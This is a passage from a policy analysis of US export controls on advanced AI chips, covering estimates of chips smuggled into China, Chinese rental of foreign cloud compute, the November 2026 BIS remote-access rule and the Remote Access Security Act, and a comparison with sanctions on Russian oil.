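The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources and methods. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS. Epoch AI modelled its count of Chinese sellers on the CNAS method and used the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and their usual sales. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both relied on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's supply-side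 count is the main part of these estimates that doesn't derive from CNAS.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on indictments or traders' accounts. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade, the method researchers use to look for goods diverted to Russia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

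The direction of the gap fits smuggling. A smuggler has a reason to mislead Malaysian customs about the goods or their destination, but much less reason to mislead Chinese customs, because China doesn't prohibit the chips' sale. Freight and insurance can't explain much of the gap, because adding 5 percent for them to Malaysia's figure raises it by only $30 million.

A more serious innocent explanation is that China may have recorded the servers by where they were made. The market research firm TrendForce reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there at the end of 2024, with a monthly output of up to 5,000 racks. A server made in Johor that reached China through Singapore could add to China's figure but not to Malaysia's. Servers also include machines without restricted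 chips. The gap is therefore consistent with the $3 billion of smuggling in Juniewicz's title but doesn't prove it.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Smugglers often charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if Chinese customs recorded those prices, the estimate would fall to between 90,000 and 120,000. Both estimates fit within Epoch AI's total, and neither should be added to it, because that total already allows for undetected smuggling and includes chips missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres.

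The authorities have intercepted very little by comparison. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had stopped a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). That is less than half a percent of the trade gap. The following month a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Malaysian officials can see individual export declarations, so their review could establish how much of the gap has an innocent cause.

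### Whether the late 2026 disclosures raise the estimate

The largest new allegation concerns Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Information reported, based on two people who know her, that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments that took about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China (cited in Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, cautions that it is unclear how many of the chips were Megaspeed's. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

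Suppose the report is right, all the chips arrived by the end of 2025, and each was equivalent to one H100. The alleged total would then rise from 282,000 to about 520,000 if none of the chips were already in Epoch AI's database, or to about 470,000 if they included Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 would mean that 70 to 80 percent of all smuggling had been uncovered. That is possible but close to the top of Epoch AI's own range, so a higher estimate would be reasonable.

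Epoch AI had already allowed for undetected smuggling, and some of the chips in the new total may be among those it assumed were hidden. The assumed detection rate therefore has to rise as more smuggling comes to light, so it would not be reasonable to divide the new total by 25 percent, which would give about 2 million.

Other evidence supports parts of the story but doesn't show how many chips got through. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) describes a network of Chinese companies centred on Alice Huang. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. That is better evidence of smuggling than a chip missing from Malaysia, because it places the hardware in China. *Nvidia's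 Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but a developer could leave such traces after renting the chips legally abroad.

The Supermicro allegation also looks stronger. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok company, OBON, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

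However, Nvidia now says that after visiting more warehouses it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If this is true, the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's database would be removed, and the rough supply-side calculation at 25 percent detection would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000. But Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found at the additional sites. According to Grunewald, Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

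The low end of Epoch AI's range now looks too low. The evidence doesn't yet support a particular new median, because nobody has published the dates and models of the 240,000 chips or their overlap with known cases. As of late November, Epoch AI had not revised its April total. That total covers chips only through the end of 2025, so any of the 240,000 that arrived in 2026 would belong in a later estimate.

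### The share of Chinese and world compute

Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Whether that is fair depends on which total the smuggled chips are compared with.

| Estimate of smuggled chips, end of 2025 | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 660,000 | World total of about 20 million | 3% |
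| Epoch AI: 660,000 | All AI compute in China, about 1.9 million | 35% |
| ChinaTalk: 452,000 | All AI compute in China, about 1.8 million | 25% |
| ChinaTalk: 452,000 | The same plus compute rented abroad, about 2.8 million | 16% |

Three percent is a small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, but smuggled chips are a major source of supply for China, about as large as its lawful purchases of foreign chips, which ChinaTalk puts at 460,000 H100-equivalents. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the compute in China, and at the high end more than half.

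The shares also depend on measuring chips by arithmetic speed. China lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia had cut their speed. But the H20 has fast memory and is arguably better than the H100 for running finished models, according to ChinaTalk. Smuggled chips therefore matter more for training new models than for running finished ones, provided their owners can keep them working without Nvidia's support.

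## Restricting computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can rent an advanced AI chip in a foreign data centre instead of smuggling one into China. It sends its data and instructions over the network and downloads the trained model. Until November 2026, US export rules generally allowed this. ChinaTalk estimates that renting gave Chinese companies more than twice as much computing power as smuggling did.

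### Why renting was generally lawful

When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Jakarta, the server stays in Jakarta and its owner keeps it. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed a company to let foreigners use software on its American server, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

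These opinions later left a gap in the AI chip controls. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese-headquartered company, even outside China. Some companies wondered whether this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). So a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary couldn't buy a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent the same rack from a Singaporean company without one.

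BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its chip export licences, but historically did not (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). Such conditions would still have missed many rentals, because sellers generally didn't need a licence to ship chips to a non-Chinese company in Singapore or Malaysia.

Providers' past deals may not all be legally safe. In the new rule, BIS makes several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster call these assertions significant but contestable.

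### The known deals

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Tan cites. In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

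Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot reports a steady shift to foreign data centres after April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. An executive at a Singaporean data centre company called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and needed to comply with the export rules. The largest project is probably a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, and this cluster is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate.

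Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years, so neither side can easily drop them.

### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk puts the total at about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It calls this part of its count of Chinese compute "the mother of all uncertainties". ChinaTalk assigns a range to each known cluster, adds ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres based on tender documents and press reports, and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered deals. The multiplier is a guess, like the detection rate in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling.

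King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates a ceiling and a floor for the computing power that Chinese companies rent. The ceiling starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power leaves about 16 million. Excluding the chips that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American AI laboratories leaves about 11 million, and sorting through Nvidia's remaining customers lowers the ceiling to about 9 million. Chinese companies could rent that much only if nobody else rented anything. The floor is 670,000, the total of the rentals that journalists and others have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to this.

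The two estimates are fairly close, but both rely heavily on press reports of the same deals. A colleague at ChinaTalk independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That supports the total more than the rented share, because an error in the rented share could cancel out an error in the count of smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

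King also writes that rentals could be adding over 60 percent to China's compute. This assumes that China has only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own (King's rental estimate of 670,000 ÷ 0.6). If China instead has 1.8 million, which is ChinaTalk's figure, King's rental estimate would add 37 percent and ChinaTalk's own would add 57 percent.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is unconvincing for a single large cluster, because the chips that need very fast connections to each other are all in the same building, and the engineers in China only have to send instructions and check results. Distance matters much more to a company that wants to combine chips in Johor, Jakarta and Osaka in one run.

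### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means BIS put it into force before asking for comments, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to send them. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Following an executive order, its text uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where an earlier rule would have used "artificial intelligence", so "advanced SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips such as the H100.

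The main provision, a new § 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and servers if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

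The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, and the U.S. arms embargo list determines which customers the rule covers. Some press summaries get this wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes restrictions on data centres "in countries under U.S. arms embargoes", which would leave out Indonesia and Japan, where INF Tech and Tencent found their chips.

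In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true, and BIS can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out. The Department of Commerce also expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by leaving questions about ownership off its order form. But a seller that asks sensible questions and gets convincing false answers may still lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

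The rule applies according to the renter's ultimate parent, which prevents the simplest evasion, where a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Singapore. It also covers indirect access, so it still applies when a broker rents chips and passes the access on to a Chinese company.

The rule continues to apply after the chips have arrived. If a Thai company buys 5,000 H100s to serve Thai banks, and two years later a Shanghai AI developer rents all of them instead, the Thai company needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Export law already treats a change of use within a country as a possible transfer, so BIS can regulate this rental without declaring computing services to be exports. According to Wiley Rein, the rule narrows the agency's old position without entirely overturning it.

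Building the chip into a foreign product doesn't avoid the restrictions either. A foreign-made item with only a small share of controlled American content can normally fall outside US export rules, but Morrison Foerster explains that re-exporters can't use that exception when they know of a prohibited use.

Data centres that were already supplying significant volumes to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Johnson describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales, but shipments already on their way have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days. A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threatens its supply of new chips, but it is less clear what penalty, if any, it would face for serving the same customer with chips it already had.

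The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba run recommender systems on a huge scale and also develop leading AI models, so a provider that rents chips to either company has to find out which use they are for, though the same chips can do both.

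### The licence for five countries

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries for their risk of diversion, so the provision addresses smuggling as well as renting. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), which reports the Chinese foreign ministry's protest, describes only this part of the rule.

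Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the five-country licence if the exporter reports the transaction, but they must still comply with § 744.24. Oracle, for example, can bring chips into Malaysia without the country licence, but it needs the data-centre licence if it will use them to supply ByteDance with a significant volume of compute for training models. A Malaysian competitor needs the country licence even if all its customers are Malaysian, which gives American cloud companies an advantage in all five countries.

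In the examples below, the customers will use the chips to develop AI models, the seller knows who they are, and the data centre has no other Chinese customers.

| Arrangement | Data-centre licence (§ 744.24) | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| An Indonesian company buys 2,300 Blackwells to rent to a Shanghai start-up | Needed | Needed |
| A Japanese company buys 15,000 B200s for a data centre in Japan to rent to a Chinese technology company | Needed | Not needed |
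| An American company buys 5,000 B200s for its data centre in Malaysia to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Needed | Not needed, but the exporter must report |
| A Malaysian company buys 5,000 B200s for Malaysian customers | Not needed | Needed |
| A Singaporean company buys 200 B200s to rent to a Shanghai start-up | Not needed, because the volume is too small | Needed |
| An American company buys 5,000 B200s for a data centre in Virginia to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Not needed | Not needed |

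The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licences or a lower status in the export control system. Those threats give Malaysia a reason to police its data centres.

### What counts as a significant volume

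The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 36,000 (2,250 × 16) and fewer of them reach the limit:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

The rule applies only above the threshold, so a data centre could rent 333 B200s to a Chinese company without a § 744.24 licence but would need one for 334. Servers usually hold eight of these chips, so the limit is 41 full servers. Some versions of the Blackwell are faster than the standard B200, so fewer of them would reach the threshold.

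Both known deals are far over the threshold. If the chips perform like B200s, INF Tech's 2,300 come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 come to 540 million, or 45 times the threshold.

The threshold is also far below what a company needs to train a leading model from scratch. Tan notes that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt such a model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, and the rule applies to a customer with a seventh as many chips. BIS evidently wants to review much more than frontier training, and the rule's preamble refers to both training and running advanced models.

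A low threshold also makes it harder to split an order into small pieces. BIS adds together linked data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system, so an operator can't put 300 B200s in each of ten connected buildings and treat them as ten small data centres. A Chinese company could still rent 300 from each of ten unrelated providers, and Tan warns that developers can spread their work over several clusters to hide its total size. Splitting could work for a start-up but hardly for the whole industry, which would need about 1,350 unlinked data centres to rent all the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate this way (1,026,000 ÷ 758).

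Lawyers may also disagree about whose use counts towards the total. Morrison Foerster refer to the aggregate compute that a data centre provides to "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley Rein describe supply to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s in the same building, they exceed the threshold together but not separately. A cautious operator will count their use together. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate from everyone else's, and expect companies to comment on how BIS calculates the total.

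### What remains outside the rule

Data centres in the United States are the largest omission. If an American cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia, BIS has no export to license, and a customer in Shanghai can rent them. Tan thinks some Chinese companies probably do this already, though there is much less evidence for this than for rentals in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies have good reason to prefer renting in a third country, because the US government can gather intelligence more easily in the United States.

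The new rule weakens that preference. A Chinese developer that loses access to chips in Johor may decide that using chips in Virginia and being watched is better than having none. Tan therefore argues for closing both routes together. Until Congress acts, the United States may end up hosting some of the computing that its rule pushes out of Malaysia.

The headquarters test also has limits. If the founders of a Chinese company move both the business and its parent company to Singapore, the company may no longer count as Chinese, even if its engineers stay in Hangzhou. Hidden owners are another problem, as the dispute over Megaspeed shows. Some Chinese companies will also qualify for the recommender exemption, then use spare capacity for something else.

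### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over cloud services that let foreigners use controlled items remotely, including chips located in the United States. Tan reports that BIS could then impose civil and criminal penalties on providers that broke its regulations. The act wouldn't ban any rental by itself. BIS would still have to write rules and decide which customers needed a licence.

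The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House has since passed a revised bill, H.R. 2683. The Senate's text, S. 3519, was still before a committee when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, analysed it later in 2026 in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. Unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

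The two bills differ mainly in which services they cover. The Senate text applies only to infrastructure services, where the customer rents bare machines and installs its own software. IAPS considers this too narrow, because a Chinese developer could train the same model on a platform service, where the provider also manages the training software. IAPS recommends adding platform services but not ordinary online software.

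The House text appears to cover online software too, which could include a chatbot that runs an American AI model. If so, BIS might be able to restrict access to the models themselves. The Commerce Secretary has already tried something similar, in a letter requiring the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic shut off access, although IAPS finds it unclear whether the letter covered people who only used the models remotely. IAPS thinks Congress should define the limits of this power if it wants BIS to have it.

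The Senate bill may be narrower than the existing rule in one respect. According to IAPS's summary, the bill covers entities located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and persons subject to those countries' jurisdiction. It may not cover a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, whereas the subsidiary's coverage under § 744.24 depends on its ultimate parent.

The act's more important change would be to extend the controls to American data centres. It would also give the controls on foreign data centres a firmer legal basis, but that may matter less, because a company that challenged the November rule in court would face the same limits on judicial review as FedEx did.

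### The case for limits

It makes little sense to forbid a company to buy a chip while letting it rent thousands of the same chip. Tan argues that rented chips are more than sufficient for training leading models and analysing intelligence, although some military systems need a chip on board, such as an autonomous weapon that may lose its connection. Renting can also give Chinese companies better chips than they can lawfully buy. China can't lawfully import Blackwells, and King reports that each approved Chinese customer may buy at most 75,000 H200s, but neither restriction applied to rentals.

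The size of the market makes the gap more serious. If ChinaTalk is roughly right, Chinese companies rent more computing power than all Chinese chipmakers have supplied to date, about 904,000 H100-equivalents. Stopping every smuggler would then leave their largest source of computing power in place. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing gaps that China had used "for years".

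Limits would also give Washington something to bargain with, because a Chinese company that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia has less reason to care whether the United States will sell it H200s. Case-by-case licences suit bargaining, but they also let an administration trade the control away, as one did in part with the H200.

Some supporters add that rentals help Chinese developers catch up with the American companies that spent billions on their models. Nvidia replies that developers who use American chips become dependent on American technology. Both could be true, but a developer that rents chips is less dependent than one that buys them, because it can leave when the contract ends and its government is already pressing it to use Chinese chips.

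### The objections

Some opponents of the rule would rather have kept cloud limits in reserve. Their reasoning, as Tan explains it, is that the United States can cut off rented compute only once, and acting too early would give up leverage in a later crisis for a small gain now. Acting early would also give China more time to build up its own chip industry. But if the United States waits, companies can train models on rented chips and keep those models after a cutoff. Long contracts also make a sudden cutoff more disruptive for providers with each year of waiting.

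A second worry is that restricting rentals would cost the US government information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese customers may be revealing what they can do. The same conflict arose when SWIFT expelled the Iranian banks. The worry is less persuasive for rented chips, because few people seem to be watching how they are used. Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what customers run. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say. An Indonesian provider has even less reason to inform Washington. A licence application would at least require someone to name the customer, so the worry is a stronger argument against refusing every licence than against requiring one.

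China has threatened to retaliate. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November the country's commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". The warning came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). The threat is credible because China has retaliated before. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to more subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, partly in response and partly because of American tariffs. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, and American arms makers need them. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. A government that isn't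 prepared to bear retaliation will probably not keep a control for long, though supporters of cloud limits can fairly say that China might retaliate against any effective control.

Data centre operators might also buy Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. They would struggle to find enough in the short term, since Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. Even everything China's chipmakers have produced so far would not replace the computing power that Chinese companies are thought to rent abroad. The objection is stronger over several years, because Southeast Asia's market for data centre space is growing faster than the rest of the world's, and a country that builds its next generation of data centres around Chinese hardware may not switch back.

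Governments in the region also object that the rule restricts which customers companies on their territory may serve, and that the host country loses the revenue if those companies comply. Malaysia has shown that it will control AI chips under its own law when it considers this in its interest, but it may be less willing to help if Washington threatens it with import restrictions.

The last objection is that the rules would burden providers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that BIS is already stretched by hardware controls, so cloud companies will have to do most of the checking. This should cost little for ordinary customers. At the price Tencent agreed to, renting out 333 B200s would bring in about $27 million, so a provider could afford to investigate the customer's owners. It could also turn the customer away, because cloud providers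 have no general duty to serve everyone.

Monitoring customers after they sign is harder. The provider has to notice if a customer gets a Chinese parent company, or starts training a language model on chips it rented for recommending videos. It can learn of a new parent from company records and the terms of the contract. To detect a new use, it may have to examine what the customer is running, which most cloud companies have promised not to do.

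## Testing how far the comparison with oil shipping holds

By October 2026 the shadow fleet was carrying two-thirds of Russia's seaborne oil. Chip smugglers use many of the same tricks as tanker owners, but chip controls may not leak as badly, because some of the differences between oil and chips help the enforcer, though others help the smuggler.

| Point of comparison | Sanctioned Russian oil | Controlled AI chips | Chip controls, compared with oil sanctions |
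|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of passage | Coastal states must usually let the tanker through | No comparable right, though WTO transit rules can matter in third countries | Harder to evade |
| Who owns the supply | Russia, the target | American designers and their suppliers | Harder to evade |
| Number of suppliers | Many shipowners and insurers | Few designers and foundries, many resellers | Harder at the factory, much the same among resellers |
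| Substitutes | Older ships and Russian insurance do the job | Chinese chips are weaker and scarce | Harder to evade for now |
| Aim | Less revenue | Less access | Easier to defeat, because every chip that arrives counts |
| Resale price | Below the world price | Above the world price | Easier, because smugglers earn more |
| Lifespan | A buyer burns it once | Several years of use | Easier, because one delivery lasts |
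| Support after sale | None | Software, spare parts and repairs | Harder to evade |
| Ease of hiding | The ship is visible but its owner may not be | A server fits in a crate, but a large data centre is visible | Easier in transit, harder in large clusters |
| Use at a distance | Impossible | Possible by renting | Easier to evade |

### Supply, substitutes and aims

The most important difference is who owns the supply. Russia already had the oil and only needed to replace Western ships, insurers and buyers, and a 20-year-old tanker carries crude about as well as a new one. China has no equivalent supply of chips, so a Chinese company that can't buy, smuggle or rent an Nvidia chip has to use a less powerful domestic one.

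Having few suppliers doesn't guarantee control, though. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and the Ascend 910C uses two. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), puts the H200's processing power about 32 percent above the 910C's. At that ratio, three million dies could have supplied about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if Huawei had got every one into a working chip. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled through 2025, so the largest leak may have come from the stage of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers.

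The two policies also have different aims. The G7 wanted to reduce Russia's oil revenue, and every barrel sold at a discount does that. The chip controls aim to limit access, so each server that reaches Shanghai is a partial failure, whatever the buyer paid. High prices still limit how many chips a company with a fixed budget can buy, but they won't stop a weapons laboratory that needs only 50.

### Prices, lifespan and hiding

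AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites one person familiar with the matter on unofficial prices in mainland China at the end of October. A server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan, or roughly $3 million. At that price, about two dozen Blackwell servers, which would fit in a lorry, are worth as much as 700,000 barrels of Russian oil, the load of a medium-sized tanker.

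A smuggled server also keeps working. According to IFP, developers have used recent generations of AI chips to train leading models for about four years on average, whereas Russia has to get new cargoes past the sanctions every day. But newer chips soon make the old ones less important, so a developer that relies on smuggling has to keep smuggling to stay near the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. After four more years at that rate, a quarter's sales would supply about 39 times as much computing power as now (2.5⁴).

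Large clusters are difficult to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite imagery, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Such imagery can show that somebody is running many chips, but not who sold them. A buyer with a few dozen servers can put them in an ordinary building, but can't train the largest models there.

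A refinery needs nothing from the seller once it has the crude, but a cluster of smuggled chips has to run without Nvidia's support. The lack of support also hinders large buyers more than small ones.

### The likenesses that survive

Shell companies hide owners in both trades, but they are more effective in the chip trade. Anyone with good tracking data can follow a tanker through a change of name and flag. France, for example, stopped a ship that Estonia had detained under another name. A server's serial number is harder to check because it is inside a locked building, and in the Supermicro case the defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to move the serial number stickers.

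Third countries profit from both trades too. Indian refiners get cheaper crude, and Southeast Asian data centres get Chinese tenants. Tan cites a projection that the region's data centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The United States has more influence over Malaysia than over India, because Malaysia's data centres need a continuing supply of American chips, which Washington can threaten to cut off. India's discount comes from Russia, and American pressure on Indian buyers lasted only until oil became scarce.

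Evaders in both trades adapt after each new rule, but adapting can leave them worse off. Tanker owners who switched to the Russian flag avoided having their ships boarded for false registration, but Russia became answerable for those ships. Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips rented them instead, which left cloud providers in possession of the chips, so a later rule could restrict the companies through those providers.

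Governments also rely on private firms to police customers in both oil shipping and the chip trade. The conflict of interest is sharper for chips, because a server maker that turns away a buyer loses the whole sale, while an insurer that turns away a tanker loses only a premium, which is small compared with the value of the cargo. McGuire saw the hearings on Nvidia as illustrating "the risks of outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies".

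Nvidia has begun to set its own conditions, reportedly requiring foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The threshold can push a provider to find other customers, but a provider that earned 49 percent of its revenue from Chinese companies would still pass. Providers also have to know which of their customers are Chinese. Huang told the Senate that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and shipowners cannot stop evasion of the price cap alone either.

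### Where rented compute fits

Renting computing power through the cloud can look like the hardest trade to control because customs officers have nothing to inspect. A tanker crosses the Great Belt in plain sight, but the provider and the customer may be the only ones with a record of a rental.

Once a government has found a cloud rental it wants to stop, it is in a better position than with oil or smuggled chips. Nobody can take back a barrel that a refinery has processed, and a smuggled server is out of reach in China, but a cloud provider still has the hardware and can close the account. The customer uses rented computing power hour by hour, much as a refinery uses oil, so a regulator who missed last month's use can still stop next month's, although the customer keeps any model it has trained by then.

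The closest match to cloud computing in the oil trade is insurance, because both are services that a known firm has to keep supplying. Russia got around the London insurers because a tanker can sail with a worse policy from Moscow. But a Chinese developer that loses its cloud provider in Johor has to find another with comparable chips, and those are nearly always subject to American export law. The enforcer will keep this advantage only as long as Chinese chips are too weak or scarce to replace them.

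### Whether evasion shows the controls are failing

Senators at the December 2026 hearing took a grim view of the smuggling cases. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as ways around the controls. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit.

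Considerable evidence supports them. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling and renting together supplied just over half of the computing power available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 (452,000 plus 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, out of 2.8 million). Organisations that the controls specifically target can also still buy chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) reports a purchase in October by a university with deep ties to the Chinese army. If the purpose is to keep these chips away from Chinese weapons designers, the controls have already failed in some cases, and a low national total does not change that.

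The argument is weaker if the aim is to limit how much computing power China has. Most of that half came from renting, which the rules allowed, so it points to a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, smuggling is unlikely to add up to the millions of chips China would need to come significantly closer to the big American cloud companies. Epoch AI's later central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is consistent with that judgement.

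Chip prices are a useful test of the controls. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, competition among sellers would pull the price in China down towards the price elsewhere. A large markup that persists or grows therefore counts against the view that the controls have failed, and the price of an H200 server in China tripled within a year. The controls don't explain the whole increase, because demand for AI also surged and Beijing was holding back lawful imports. The Blackwell price is a clearer signal because there are no lawful Blackwell imports to affect it.

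### Whether the controls work despite the leaks

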